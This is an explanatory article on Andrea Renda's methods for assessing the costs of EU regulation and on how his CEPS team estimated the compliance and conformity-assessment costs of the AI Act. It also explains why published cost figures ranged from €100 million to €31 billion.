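# Andrea Renda's impact assessment methods and the costing of the EU AI Act

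## Renda's methods for measuring the costs and benefits of EU rules

Before the European Commission proposes a major EU law, its officials write an impact assessment, a report that describes the problem, compares ways of dealing with it, and estimates how each would affect firms, citizens, public authorities and the environment. Andrea Renda, a researcher at the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a think tank in Brussels, has worked on how to make those estimates since the 2000s, at first mainly as a critic of the Commission's practice and then as a source of its methods. His team later used the same methods to estimate the cost of the requirements in the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence.

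### Better Regulation

Impact assessment is part of Better Regulation, the Commission's programme of rules and guidance for preparing, consulting on and evaluating EU law. Renda (2016), in *From Impact Assessment to the Policy Cycle*, traces the programme to 2002, when the Commission decided to merge several separate tests into one assessment of economic, social and environmental effects. The requirement to carry out these assessments took effect on 1 January 2003, and by 2016 the Commission had completed more than 1,000 of them. Officials work from guidelines and a much longer Toolbox of methods, both of which leave them considerable freedom. Danciu, Martens and Marneffe point out in *Assessing the quality of European Impact Assessments* (2024) that each Commission department chooses its own approach, which makes it hard to define a good assessment.

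The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, a body inside the Commission, reviews the drafts. It replaced the Impact Assessment Board under reforms of May 2015. Commission President Barroso had set up the earlier board on 14 November 2006, according to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Board Report for the year 2007* (2008). Five of the Regulatory Scrutiny Board's nine members, including the chair, come from the Commission, and four come from outside. A negative opinion sends a draft back for rewriting. Critics doubt the Board's independence because the Commission members hold the majority and can expect to return to the departments whose work they have judged. Danciu and colleagues cite research that puts the rejection rate at 39% on first submission and 7% on the second.

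Renda was a senior research fellow at CEPS before the Commission's review of this system, planned for early 2006, and he later headed the think tank's unit on regulation, innovation and the digital economy. From 2006 to 2008 he coordinated the European Network for Better Regulation, a group of 21 institutes and universities. According to the network's *Publishable Final Report* (2009), the group summarised and scored 427 impact assessments in a public database.

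### How well the Commission assessed its own laws

Renda gathered his first large body of evidence for *Impact Assessment in the EU* (2006), in which he applied a scorecard to the Commission's first 70 full impact assessments, written between 2003 and July 2005. The economist Robert Hahn and his colleagues had developed the technique in the United States. A scorecard lists features a sound assessment should have, such as a figure for costs or a comparison of options. The reader marks each feature as present or absent, then calculates the percentage of assessments that have it.

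Renda called the result a "sea of disappointment". Claire Dunlop's 2006 review of the book gives the main figures. Only 40% of the assessments quantified any costs, and 27% expressed them in money. Ten of the seventy identified the burden on business. The share that set out alternative policies and estimated their costs fell from 19% in 2003 to 4.5% in 2005. The assessments did better on breadth, as 81% covered social effects, 64% covered environmental effects, and nearly all reported on consultation. Renda blamed poor execution rather than impact assessment itself. In an article from the same period, *Getting EU impact assessment right*, he argued that a bad impact assessment is probably worse than none, because it can make a poor law look scientific.

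Dunlop raised two objections that also apply to other work based on scorecards. First, Renda had judged pilot-stage assessments by standards close to those the Commission adopted only later, in 2005. Second, the seventy documents covered very different things, from broad framework directives to non-binding initiatives, and for some of them a figure for benefits would make little sense. The first objection affects how much blame the Commission deserved, but not the percentages themselves. The second is more serious, because a low percentage across such a varied set does not show how many of the missing figures should have been included. For comparison, Dunlop noted that only 31% of American assessments quantified costs and benefits between 1996 and 1999, more than fifteen years after the United States had introduced the practice.

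The follow-up work took up that American comparison. In *A Statistical Analysis of the Quality of Impact Assessment*, Renda, Cecot and Hahn (2007) scored assessments on items such as whether they gave any quantitative information on costs or benefits, and combined the scores into two indices of quality. Quality on those indices may have declined between 2003 and mid-2005. In *An evaluation of the quality of impact assessment in the European Union*, Cecot, Hahn, Renda and the CEPS researcher Lorna Schrefler (2008) found more economic information in recent assessments, though important items were still missing. They also found that quality rose with the expected cost of the proposal, and that EU assessments reporting high total costs were about as good as American ones. The link between quality and cost partly answers Dunlop's second objection, because if officials did more work where more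 money was at stake, some of the missing analysis concerned proposals that hardly needed it.

The largest of these studies, *Regulatory Quality in the European Commission and the UK* (2012), compared the Commission with the United Kingdom, then still a member state and a heavy user of impact assessment. Fritsch, Radaelli and colleagues, again including Schrefler and Renda, coded 251 EU assessments, covering the binding proposals of 2005 to 2009, and a sample of 477 British ones from 2005 to mid-2010. They also changed the scoring rule so that officials no longer lost marks for sensible omissions if they explained them. An assessment now earned a "yes" on an item if it said why it had left that effect out, even in a single line saying that the proposal had no bearing on health.

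| Share of assessments that | EU, 2005 | EU, 2009 | UK, 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| quantified costs | 46.3% | 93.0% | 85.4% |
| quantified benefits | 24.4% | 60.5% | 62.2% |
| put costs in money | 46.3% | 86.0% | 81.7% |
| put benefits in money | 19.5% | 51.2% | 60.1% |

The Commission had caught up with Britain in four years, and it paid more attention to the environment (61% of EU assessments over the whole period, against 29% of British ones). Fritsch and colleagues concluded that impact assessment was not a mere formality in either system. *Comparing the Content of Regulatory Impact Assessments* (Fritsch, Radaelli and Schrefler, 2013), a journal version of the study, enlarged the EU sample to 296 and reached the same conclusion.

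Part of the improvement coincided with the first review board's first year of operation, when the share of EU assessments with quantified benefits rose from 37% in 2006 to 67% in 2007. The paper reports this only as a coincidence in timing. The 2012 figures are not directly comparable with those from 2006 because both the sample and the scoring rule had changed, so the rise within the later series is the safer measure.

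Although the EU assessments improved overall, they still covered benefits much less fully than costs, and only 21% compared the two by calculating net benefits or cost-effectiveness. Officials also tended to give single figures. About 17% of the assessments gave a range for costs, and only 40 of the 251 tested how much their results depended on their assumptions. A scorecard cannot detect wrong figures, because an estimate that is out by a factor of ten gets the same "yes" as an accurate one. Fritsch and colleagues accept that they cannot judge accuracy without later studies of what laws actually cost.

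### The map of regulatory effects

By 2013 the Commission wanted better guidance for its officials and paid for a study of the available methods. Renda wrote the study, *Assessing the Costs and Benefits of Regulation*, with Schrefler, Giacomo Luchetta of CEPS and Roberto Zavatta of the consultancy Economisti Associati. Its first part sorts all the effects a rule can have into six areas, so that an analyst can see what an estimate leaves out.

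The European Commission's *‘Better regulation’ toolbox* (2025) gives the example of an air quality law that requires factories to keep a register of their emissions and to stay below a pollution threshold. The right-hand column below sorts the effects of such a law into the map's six areas.

| Area | What belongs there | The air-quality law |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Direct costs | Fees and taxes, substantive compliance costs, administrative burdens, and the "hassle" of delay | New filters; staff hours spent on the register |
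| 2. Enforcement costs | Monitoring, inspections, court cases | Inspectors who measure emissions |
| 3. Indirect costs | Losses in other markets, mostly through prices, quality or supply | Dearer goods for the factories' customers |
| 4. Direct benefits | Health, safety and environmental gains; better-working markets | Less illness among people living nearby |
| 5. Indirect benefits | Gains to third parties, wider growth, and effects without a price, such as the protection of rights | Orders for the makers of filters |
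| 6. Ultimate impacts | Well-being, environmental quality, employment, GDP | Longer lives and cleaner surroundings |

Within the first area, the distinction between substantive compliance costs and administrative burdens matters most for what follows. Staying under the threshold imposes a substantive compliance cost because the factory has to change its production, while keeping a register is an administrative burden because production stays the same.

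An analyst who counts only some types of cost can easily pick the wrong option. CEPS and Economisti Associati illustrate this with two options that bring equal benefits. Option A has direct costs of €500, indirect costs of €2,500 and enforcement costs of €4,000. For option B the figures are €750, €1,500 and €6,000. On direct costs alone, A is cheaper. With indirect costs added, B is cheaper, at €2,250 against €3,000. With enforcement costs included as well, A is cheaper again, at €7,000 against €8,250. The areas of cost and benefit also affect one another. If a government frees firms from reporting on workplace safety, its inspectors may have to collect the same information themselves, or else workers become less safe.

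The study presents its map as a tentative aid, not a final set of categories. It argues that "costs" and "benefits" are merely names for bad and good effects. In practice, costs are easier for analysts to identify because they tend to be visible and immediate and fall on a group that will readily describe them, while benefits arrive late and are spread thinly. According to the study, this is why several member states look mostly at costs.

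The Commission quickly adopted the new classification, including it in its guidelines of May 2015. Renda wrote the following year that it was becoming the basis for all assessments before a law and all evaluations after it. The 2025 Toolbox still includes a version with some labels changed, and cites the 2013 study as its source. Substantive compliance costs are now called "adjustment costs", ultimate impacts are called "aggregate impacts", and enforcement costs are listed among the direct costs. The Commission also tells officials that they can usually leave out hassle costs, because nobody has defined them well. Other passages follow the study almost word for word, such as the list of ways that cutting paperwork can shift costs onto others.

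### The Standard Cost Model

A map measures nothing by itself. For the administrative corner of the first area, the Commission already had a tool, the Standard Cost Model. The Dutch government developed it to find and cut red tape, most member states copied it, and the Commission attached its own version to its guidelines in March 2006. The analyst goes through a law and picks out each duty to supply or keep information, then breaks the duty down into the activities that somebody has to perform. Each activity gets a price:

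Cost = price × time × quantity

Price is the hourly cost of the person who does the work, time is the number of hours it takes, and quantity is the number of firms multiplied by the number of times each must do it per year.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 factories must each submit the emissions register once a year, and that each submission takes 25 hours of an engineer's time and 5 hours of a clerk's. The engineer earns €40 an hour and the clerk €20. The Commission adds 25% for overheads by default, which raises the hourly costs to €50 and €25. Each factory then spends 25 × €50 + 5 × €25 = €1,375 a year, and the 1,000 factories together spend €1,375,000.

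The new law does not cause all of that cost. If national rules already oblige the factories to record much of the same data, they would do, say, 60% of the work anyway. This share is the business-as-usual factor. Subtracting it leaves €550,000, which counts as the administrative burden of the new law. Where a proposal also abolishes older duties, the EU version of the model subtracts their cost as well to give a net figure.

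The same multiplication works for substantive costs once the analyst adds purchases to working time. The Dutch government built a compliance cost tool this way, with entries for capital, staff, energy, raw materials and outsourcing, and the European Commission now gives its officials a similar procedure. Officials list the substantive requirements, count the firms, estimate labour and equipment for each requirement, subtract what firms would have spent anyway, and separate one-off from recurring costs. They should also consider grouping firms by size and whether costs will fall as firms learn. Suppose each of 1,000 factories needs a filter that costs €60,000 to buy and €2,000 a year to maintain, and one factory in five would have bought it regardless. The law then costs €48 million once and €1.6 million in every later year, nearly all of which an analyst would miss by counting only the cost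 of the register.

### Objections to the model

The most obvious objection to the model is that it measures only costs. Anyone who followed it blindly would abolish every labelling and reporting requirement, because it doesn't record their benefits. Renda and his co-authors accept this but answer that the model was never meant to decide anything alone. Its designers wanted a quick overview of existing law that showed where red tape was heaviest. CEPS and Economisti Associati write that officials assessing a new proposal can use the model by itself only in the rare case where paperwork is the sole cost and they just need to find the cheapest option. In all other cases, it is one part of a wider assessment.

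The 2013 study's defence of the model is sound as far as the design goes, but it depends on someone measuring the remaining costs and benefits. Renda's own scorecards suggest that this often did not happen. In 2009 the Commission expressed costs in money in 86% of its assessments and benefits in 51%. When only the costs have a monetary value, they tend to be treated as the overall result. The study also warns that the model is too inaccurate to fit well in a full cost-benefit analysis, where a spurious figure for paperwork can distort the comparison with other costs, and this further weakens its defence.

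Much of that inaccuracy comes from the "normally efficient" firm. The analyst prices the time that a reasonably competent business would need, and discards outliers. This is reasonable, because the inefficiency of a badly run office should not be counted as a cost of the law, and a common standard keeps estimates comparable. But someone has to decide which firms are normal, usually from a few interviews with businesses that know their answers may lead to lighter rules. The Irish government tried the method and reported that a standard cost was virtually impossible to obtain from interviews alone, because the hours varied so much with a firm's size, sector and level of risk. The business-as-usual factor, the share of an activity that firms would continue without the law, is no more reliable. The 2013 study calls it "a heroic attempt" to declare that this share is, say, 83%.

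These errors can be large at the EU level, where officials often have data from only a handful of countries and must extrapolate to the rest. CEPS did this for a rule that requires banks to report their large exposures, meaning large sums at risk with a single client. It took national figures from Germany, Austria, Denmark and the United Kingdom and scaled each up to the whole Union. The estimated cost was €16 million using the German data and €90 million using the British data.

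## How CEPS estimated the cost of the AI Act's requirements

In 2020 Renda's team applied these methods to the AI Act, which the European Commission was still preparing. The Commission wanted cost figures for its impact assessment, so it hired CEPS together with the consultancies ICF and Wavestone. The Act had no legal text yet, so the team priced five requirements that the Commission had outlined in a White Paper that year. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that the law would cost the EU economy about €1.45 billion in 2025. That figure uses the higher of two market forecasts and assumes that a tenth of AI systems are high-risk, meaning that the Act lists their use as risky enough for its main requirements to apply.

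### What the team took from the 2013 study

The cost chapter uses the 2013 map but deals almost entirely with its first area, direct costs. It counts substantive compliance costs and administrative burdens, but not hassle costs. On enforcement, it discusses the possible cost of a new European AI Board but only lists the budgets of existing EU bodies, including €14.4 million for the European Data Protection Supervisor in 2018 and €358.1 million for the European Medicines Agency in 2020.

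The procedure also comes from CEPS and Economisti Associati, which had set out ten steps for costing a rule. The AI Act team copied the steps almost word for word.

| Steps in the 2013 study | What the AI team did |
|---|---|
| 1–2. List the substantive duties and the information duties | Broke the five requirements down into activities |
| 3. Count who must comply | Converted forecast spending on AI into "AI units" |
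| 4. Work out how a normally efficient firm would comply | Took times from German government tables |
| 5. Subtract business as usual | Inferred it from how much data each sector uses |
| 6. Divide firms into groups | Used sectors for step 5, and firm size only for quality management systems |
| 7–8. Price the duties | Charged €32 an hour, plus purchases and extra staff |
| 9. Allow for change over time | Assumed that firms would become better prepared each year |
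| 10. Add everything up | Used EU averages, once for all AI and once for high-risk AI |

The team used EU averages, so it did not have to choose a country, a choice that had strongly affected the earlier bank-reporting estimate. The result therefore does not show the differences that still exist between countries.

### The cost of one AI unit

The Standard Cost Model multiplies costs by the number of cases, but nobody knew how many AI systems Europe would produce. The team therefore defined an "AI unit" as €170,000 of development cost, so a €340,000 system counts as two units and an €85,000 system as half a unit. The team based this value on $200,000, the midpoint of the $100,000 to $300,000 price range that company web pages listed for a customised system.

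To estimate working time, the team used tables that the German government had developed with its Federal Statistical Office. The tables list how many minutes common activities, such as checking data or holding a meeting, take at different levels of complexity. German ministries all follow the same guidelines when they estimate compliance costs, according to *Cost Transparency*, a page by the NKR, the council that checks their estimates. For the training data requirement, the team identified nine tasks, the longest of which was testing, at 1,685 minutes. Together, the nine tasks take 5,180.5 minutes, or about 86 hours, and cost €2,763.

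| Requirement | Minutes | Labour at €32 an hour | Purchases and extra staff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 5,180.5 | €2,763 | none | €2,763 |
| Documents and record-keeping | 2,231 | €1,190 | €3,200 | €4,390 |
| Provision of information | 6,800 | €3,627 | none | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | 1,620 | €864 | €6,900 | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | 4,750 | €2,533 | €8,200 | €10,733 |
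| All five | 20,581.5 | €10,977 | €18,300 | €29,277 |

The €18,300 consists of a fifth of a full-time post (€12,800), security testing (€5,000) and a €500 purchase. Total compliance costs are 17.2% of the unit's value.

Officials already use the German tables for many other laws, so the team did not have to invent task times that suited its case. But the tables describe ordinary administrative work, and Renda and colleagues concede that they don't fit human oversight well. For that requirement, the team mostly assumed a tenth of a data scientist's time. Over 60% of the unit cost comes from such assumptions about staff and purchases rather than from the tables. The team put no price on some items, including extra data storage and the redesign of systems to make them explainable. For security testing, it used the bottom of its own range of €5,000 to €10,000.

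The team checked its figures with businesses through a workshop, a questionnaire and follow-ups with individual firms, and held a separate workshop with accreditation and standards bodies. The experts' clearest complaint was about the €32 wage, Eurostat's average for the information and communication sector, which most of the experts at one workshop thought too low for AI specialists. The team replied that its critics worked in the richer member states, whereas the study needed an EU average. This reply addresses wage differences between countries but not between occupations, because the sector average also covers many people who earn less than a data scientist. Doubling the wage for all labour, including the extra staff, would raise the unit cost to about €53,000, or 31% of the unit's value, though the team did not make this calculation.

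### From one unit to the EU economy

The team then needed the number of units. It took two forecasts of the world AI market, from Grand View Research (2020) and Allied Market Research (2018), and assigned the EU 22% of each, which was its share of the market for AI software. The higher forecast gives EU investment of €66.3 billion in 2025:

€66.3 billion ÷ €170,000 ≈ 390,000 AI units

390,000 × €29,277 ≈ €11.4 billion

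The lower forecast gives €31.7 billion of investment and a cost of €5.5 billion. The team thought the higher forecast more likely because several forecasts made after the pandemic began were consistent with it.

This method makes compliance costs rise in proportion to investment. Renda and colleagues defend it with an example of three developers. One sells the same system to three customers for €50,000 each, another builds a system for €190,000, and the third builds an advanced one for €340,000. Together they sell €680,000 worth of AI, which counts as four units, although only three systems go through the compliance process. The advanced system counts twice because it needs more work. This is a practical way to allow for complexity without studying every kind of AI separately.

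The assumption that compliance costs are proportional to development costs is less plausible for very cheap or very expensive systems. Meeting all five requirements would cost about €2,900 for a system that costs €17,000 to develop and about €2.9 million for one that costs €17 million, although both developers have to read the same law. The approach also treats market spending as development cost, which is correct only if developers break even, as the team assumes. A later study of small firms, described on the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, used the AI-unit method in one scenario and replaced total market value with the value of research and development in another.

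The team considers the exact value of €170,000 unimportant, because experts judged the costs as a percentage of it and would have scaled their answers to any other value. But the German tables give times in minutes. If the team had chosen a unit of €340,000 and kept the same times and purchases, the estimated cost to the EU would have halved. The choice of value is harmless only if the experts did judge costs in proportion to it.

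The chapter calls the €29,277 an annual cost, and the extra staff do have yearly salaries, but the team multiplies it only by the units for a single year. Systems from earlier years that are still in use would need staff too. If the law had applied from 2022, as the team assumed, and a tenth of the units from 2022 to 2024 were high-risk and still in use, staff for those systems would add about €755 million in 2025, before any deduction for business as usual. The study does not give this figure. Some of this cost may already be in the total, because customers' yearly spending on AI can include payments for older systems. Elsewhere the team describes the same €29,277 as covering activities over a system's whole life, in which case there is nothing to add.

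### Business as usual and the high-risk share

The €11.4 billion assumes that firms do nothing the law requires until it forces them to. To correct this, the team needed a business-as-usual factor. CEPS and Economisti Associati had suggested asking firms and experts, or comparing regulated firms with similar unregulated ones. The AI team instead used an index of how much data each sector uses, reasoning that firms that handle a lot of data already manage it well and know the rules on it. For the transport sector, the calculation runs as follows:

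1. In 2016 the index stood at 0.318 for the IT sector and 0.032 for transport. The team raised these to about 0.370 and 0.042 for 2020, to reflect the general spread of digital technology.
2. Dividing the transport figure by the IT figure gives a preparedness score of 0.1125.
3. The team assumed that IT, the best-prepared sector, would avoid half of the compliance cost. Transport, with a score of 0.1125, avoids 5.6%.
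4. The team then assumed that the scores of all other sectors would rise by 5% in 2021, 10% in 2022, 50% in 2023, 75% in 2024 and 100% in 2025, but never above IT's. Transport reaches 0.68 and avoids 34%.

The saving in 2025 averages 36% across 17 sectors, weighted by their size and use of AI. This lowers the EU cost from €11.4 billion to €7.3 billion and the cost per unit to €18,629.

Most of the 36% saving comes from the yearly increases in the last step, for which the team had no data. With constant scores, the saving would be 9%. The team justifies the increases by saying that firms will get used to the new requirements, but business as usual should include only what firms would do without the law. Learning does reduce costs, and the 2013 procedure allows for it in a separate step. Counting it as business as usual makes it look as if firms would have done over a third of the work anyway.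 The index is also a weak guide to the most expensive requirements, since a firm with a lot of data may still have no human oversight or security testing.

Finally, the team assumed that 10% of AI systems would be high-risk, which reduces the €7.3 billion to €726 million. With the lower market forecast, the result is €347 million. The team gave no evidence for the 10% and said that the true share is unknown and depends on the legal definition. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) says that the Commission expected between 5% and 15%. With that range, the higher estimate would fall between €363 million and €1.09 billion.

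The 10% figure also rests on the assumptions that high-risk systems cost as much to develop as others and that firms will keep building them. Some firms told the team they might avoid regulated AI altogether. As Renda and colleagues note, this would lower the compliance cost, because a system that nobody builds has none. But the customers who would have used it lose out, and their loss is an indirect cost under the 2013 map.

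### The cost of conformity assessment

Besides the cost of meeting the requirements, firms must pay for a conformity assessment to prove that they have met them. The team expected an outside organisation, known as a notified body, to carry out this assessment, and modelled two procedures on the EU's rules for medical devices. In a type examination, the notified body examines a single product. Under full quality assurance, it audits the firm's quality management system (the documented procedures that keep its products up to standard) and reviews the documentation for each product.

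For a type examination of one AI unit, the firm spends 150 hours on the technical file, a figure taken from laptops, at a cost of €4,800. The notified body charges €400 an hour for 16 hours of review and 19 hours of testing, and €300 an hour for 14 hours of auditing, which comes to €18,200. The total is €23,000. If the product already has to undergo another conformity assessment, the team halves the cost of the file and the testing, which lowers the total to €16,800.

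The team compared these results with similar procedures and found them reasonable. Certification costs about €24,800 for a laptop and €25,200 to €31,000 for a lift. But the closest comparisons are security certificates for IT products, which cost €25,000 to €35,000 in France and about €40,000 in the Netherlands. All of these costs are above the team's figures. Experts at the workshop also expected testing to cost more than the team had assumed in one of its comparisons, because no common procedures for testing AI existed.

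To estimate the EU total, the team assumed that 70% of high-risk products would already need another assessment. This gives an average cost of €18,660 per unit, or €727 million for about 39,000 high-risk units in 2025. Adding the €726 million for the requirements themselves brings the total to €1.45 billion. The team didn't publish a lower estimate of this total, but the same calculation with the lower market forecast gives about €695 million.

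The €727 million assumes that every unit goes through a type examination, but experts from the medical device industry told Renda and colleagues in interviews that notified bodies seldom, if ever, examine software this way. The team reports that nobody can test software exhaustively, and that notified bodies lack the expertise and fear legal consequences if they miss a harmful defect. It concludes that type examination of AI does not seem feasible at present. The team used it for the total anyway because it could not estimate how many firms would choose each procedure. When asked which they would prefer, five of 11 workshop participants chose full quality assurance and none chose type examination.

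### Setting up a quality management system

The team relied mainly on Koen Cobbaert, a health software specialist at Philips, for the cost of full quality assurance. He described a firm with 100 employees that brings one product to market. Six of the 11 workshop participants considered his figures the most realistic. The table shows the costs for a firm that has no quality management system yet.

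| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Setting up the quality management system | €80,100–160,100 |
| Training staff | €1,600 |
| Audit by a notified body | €32,550–65,100 |
| Setting up an information security system | €30,000 |
| Audit of the security system | €32,550 |
| Documenting the quality management system | €3,200 |
| Documenting the product | €10,000–30,000 |
| Review of the product documents | €3,000–7,500 |
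| **Total, once** | **€193,000–330,050** |
| Yearly audit (€9,000) and one full-time employee (€62,400) | €71,400 a year |

Even the lower total exceeds the €170,000 it costs to develop an AI unit. However, firms can spread most of this cost over later products, and many will only have to upgrade an existing system, which costs €117,750 to €174,800. (The study's table swaps the headings for the two kinds of firm, but the text is correct.) The team also assigns firms with an existing system the full €71,400 a year, despite having said that the employee's salary is business as usual for them. Without the salary, they would pay only the €9,000 for the audit.

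The team treated about half of the one-off costs, and all of the yearly ones, as independent of the number of staff. A firm with 50 employees therefore pays €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year, about four-fifths of what a firm twice its size pays. This is more realistic than the proportional costs that the same chapter uses for the AI unit, but the two approaches are hard to reconcile. The €1.45 billion total excludes all of these costs because it is based on the assumption that no firm uses this procedure.

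### Costs left out of the estimate

The team left out fees for outside lawyers and consultants. It argued that the fees depend on a firm's size, its in-house expertise and the final wording of the law, and that nobody could yet say how many hours a product would need. This is a fair reason for not giving a precise figure, but leaving the fees out in effect counts them as zero. Many firms told the team that they would need legal advice for every requirement, partly to avoid breaking data protection law while complying with the AI Act. Rates ranged from €250 to €1,600 an hour, so ten hours of advice would add between €2,500 and €16,000 to the €29,277 for each unit. Everyone consulted agreed that small firms would suffer most, because they rarely employ lawyers of their own.

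The estimates are also for an industry that has already adjusted to the law. Renda and colleagues call it "almost futile" to estimate one-off costs for the whole economy before the requirements and test procedures are clear. They expect costs to be higher in the first years, as firms train their staff and a rush of applications to too few notified bodies would push up fees. They also don't estimate the value of the sales a firm loses while it waits for its certificate.

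They also could not determine who would pay when several firms contribute to one system. If a manufacturer buys an AI system and retrains it on its own data, a notified body would probably have to audit both the manufacturer's data and the original developer's. Developers who build on open-source or pre-trained systems may be unable to provide any information about the training data.

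## Why the same study yielded such different cost figures

Most of the cost figures cited in the debate about the AI Act came from the CEPS study, yet they range from €100 million to €31 billion. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment*, published with the proposed law in April 2021, put the cost of the requirements at €100 million to €500 million in 2025. *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (July 2021), by Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, put it at €31 billion over five years. The center is part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a pro-industry think tank in the United States. *The Executive Brief* (2025), by the European trade association DIGITALEUROPE, gave €3.3 billion a year.

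All three figures start from the study's cost of €29,277 for one AI unit. They differ in the multiplier and in what is subtracted.

| Figure | Published by | Requirements counted | Share of AI covered | Business as usual deducted | Period and area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| €100–500 million | European Commission | Three of five | 5–15% | Yes | 2025, EU |
| €726 million | Renda and colleagues | All five | 10% | Yes | 2025, EU |
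| €3.3 billion | DIGITALEUROPE | All five | 10% | Yes | 2025, world |
| €31 billion | Mueller | All five | 100% | No | 2021–2025, EU |

### The Commission's €100 million to €500 million

The Commission first removed two of the five requirements from the calculation. It argued that firms have to make a product robust and accurate anyway for it to work, and that human oversight is an operating cost for the user of an AI system, not its supplier.

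| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Cost of all five requirements for one AI unit | €29,277 |
| Remove robustness and accuracy (€10,733) | €18,544 |
| Remove human oversight (€7,764) | €10,780 |
| Deduct about a third as business as usual | €6,000–7,000 |
| Express as a share of the €170,000 development cost | 4–5% |
| Apply to €65 billion of AI investment in 2025 | About €3 billion |
| Take the 5–15% of systems that are high-risk | €100–500 million |

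The rounding slightly favours the law's critics, since €6,000 to €7,000 is only 3.5% to 4.1% of €170,000. With the study's exact figures, the same steps give about €134 million to €401 million.

Leaving out human oversight is harder to defend. The Commission estimates that it costs a user €5,000 to €8,000 a year, about a tenth of a full-time post, and notes under its summary table that the totals exclude it. But many of these users are European firms, and under the 2013 map their spending is a direct cost of the law, just like the supplier's. The Commission also writes, when discussing competitiveness, that it makes no economic difference whether the developer or the user must meet an obligation, because developers pass their costs on. Including human oversight, with the same one-third deduction, would add roughly €96 million to €289 million.

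The Commission also seems to have deducted business-as-usual costs twice. It dropped the whole robustness requirement because firms already do that work, then took a third off the other requirements for the same reason. That third matches the study's 36%, which was an average for all five requirements, including robustness. Robustness costs €10,733, which is close to 36% of the €29,277 total. If firms already do all the robustness work, that accounts for the study's entire deduction and leaves nothing to take off the cost of data, documents and information. When CEPS later explained the deduction to the public, its example of work that firms already do was making AI systems accurate.

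The Commission does not deduct any cost twice, because it takes the third only off the requirements that remain. It also expects firms to learn quickly how to combine the legal checks with their own testing, and developers of high-risk systems to take more care than average. These expectations support a larger deduction than the study's, but the Commission offers no data to show how much larger. Its two deductions together remove 68% of the cost of the four requirements other than human oversight. Without the second, the range would be about €210 million to €630 million.

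The high-risk share of 5% to 15% is also a judgement. The Commission reasoned that the law would cover only exceptional cases, and acknowledged that legislators had not yet settled the high-risk list. Meeri Haataja, who runs an AI governance company, and Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology, repeat the range in *Reflections on the EU’s AI Act* (2022) without making a new estimate. Their separate paper, *What costs should we expect from the EU’s AI Act?*, criticises the Commission's analysis and comments on Mueller's, but considers only individual organisations and leaves the wider economy for later. This makes the problem easier, because the EU total depends on the high-risk share, which is irrelevant to a firm that knows its product is on the list.

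Such a firm's costs depend more on how strictly the authorities interpret each requirement. Haataja and Bryson argue that firms cannot meet the draft's requirement for bias-free data and should instead have to document proportionate effort. The study's estimate of €2,763 for training data could be about right for documenting that effort, but no budget would be large enough to remove all bias.

The Commission expected compliance checks to cost around €100 million, while the study estimated €727 million. Different assumptions explain most of the gap. The study assumed that an outside body would examine every high-risk system, whereas the proposal let most providers check their own. Only AI used as a safety component in certain products, and remote biometric identification in public places, would need an outside assessment. The Commission also assumed a lighter procedure, a review of each product's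 documents costing €3,000 to €7,500, compared with the study's average of €18,660.

### Mueller's €31 billion

The study lists the yearly cost to the EU if the law covered every AI system and firms were not already doing any of the required work. Under the higher market forecast, the figures for 2021 to 2025 are €2.66 billion, €3.83 billion, €5.51 billion, €7.93 billion and €11.41 billion. They total €31.3 billion, which is almost certainly where Mueller's number comes from. CEPS supposed that he had multiplied total AI investment in those years by 17%, which gives the same total.

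The study does not print five-year totals, but its yearly figures give the following sums.

| Upper EU estimates, added up for 2021–2025 | Total |
|---|---|
| All AI, no deduction | €31.3 billion |
| 10% of AI, no deduction | €3.1 billion |
| 10% of AI, business as usual deducted | €2.4 billion |
| The same, with conformity assessment | €4.4 billion |

CEPS replied on 24 September 2021 that the €31 billion figure was grossly exaggerated because Mueller had applied the costs to all AI and ignored business as usual. The first objection is correct and explains nearly all of the difference. The main requirements apply only to high-risk systems, which alone divides the total by ten. Accounting for business as usual, the part of the calculation with the weakest evidence, lowers the total by less than a quarter.

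A Commission official made the same point about scope to Tech Monitor. Mueller answered that the Commission's share was arbitrary and that the sectors on the high-risk list make up as much as 35% of the European economy. CEPS pointed out that the law lists particular uses within a sector, so in education it covers systems that assess students or decide on admission, but not every program that a school buys. Even with a 35% share, the headline figure of €31.3 billion would fall to about €11 billion. The 35% isn't a strict upper limit, though, because Mueller's list of sectors leaves out manufacturing, where AI safety components in machinery can be high-risk.

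Mueller was more persuasive on business as usual. When the official argued that firms already make their systems robust to sell them, Mueller replied that the law was then hardly needed. The official answered that safety and fundamental rights cannot depend on companies' goodwill. Both can be right if most firms are careful and a minority are not. In that case, the law's costs and benefits both come from that minority, so anyone who deducts a large share of the costs as business as usual should also expect a smaller improvement in safety.

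Mueller's forecast that AI investment would fall by a fifth is difficult to reconcile with the €31 billion compliance figure. Tech Monitor gives the loss as €10.9 billion over the same period, which implies total investment of about €55 billion, whereas the compliance figure is based on €182 billion. Mueller may have used a narrower measure of investment for the forecast, but then the two figures are not comparable. According to ITIF, he also left out some costs because he could not quantify them, including the departure of entrepreneurs to countries with fewer rules.

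The cost estimates used start dates that proved too early. Renda's team assumed that the law would apply from 2022, and Mueller's total even includes 2021. In a March 2026 letter about a package of amendments to the Act, DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026), trade associations were still asking legislators to postpone the coming deadlines.

### The €400,000 small firm

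Mueller's press release for the Center for Data Innovation, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, also put the cost to a typical small or mid-sized firm with a high-risk system at up to €400,000, a figure that proved as durable as the €31 billion. CEPS objected that its own estimate was €193,000 to €330,000 to set up a quality management system, plus €71,400 a year. It guessed that Mueller had added €330,000 and €71,400.

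Renda's team had done the same addition, giving a first-year total of €264,400 to €401,450 for a firm with 100 employees and no quality management system, including the assessment of one product. CEPS was therefore wrong to treat the number as if it did not come from its study, though it had reason to complain about how Mueller used it. He applied it to businesses with up to 50 employees, for which the study's upper figure is €319,000. A firm of that size that already has a quality management system would pay €159,000 to €202,000, or roughly €97,000 to €140,000 without the salary that Renda's team regards as business as usual for such firms.

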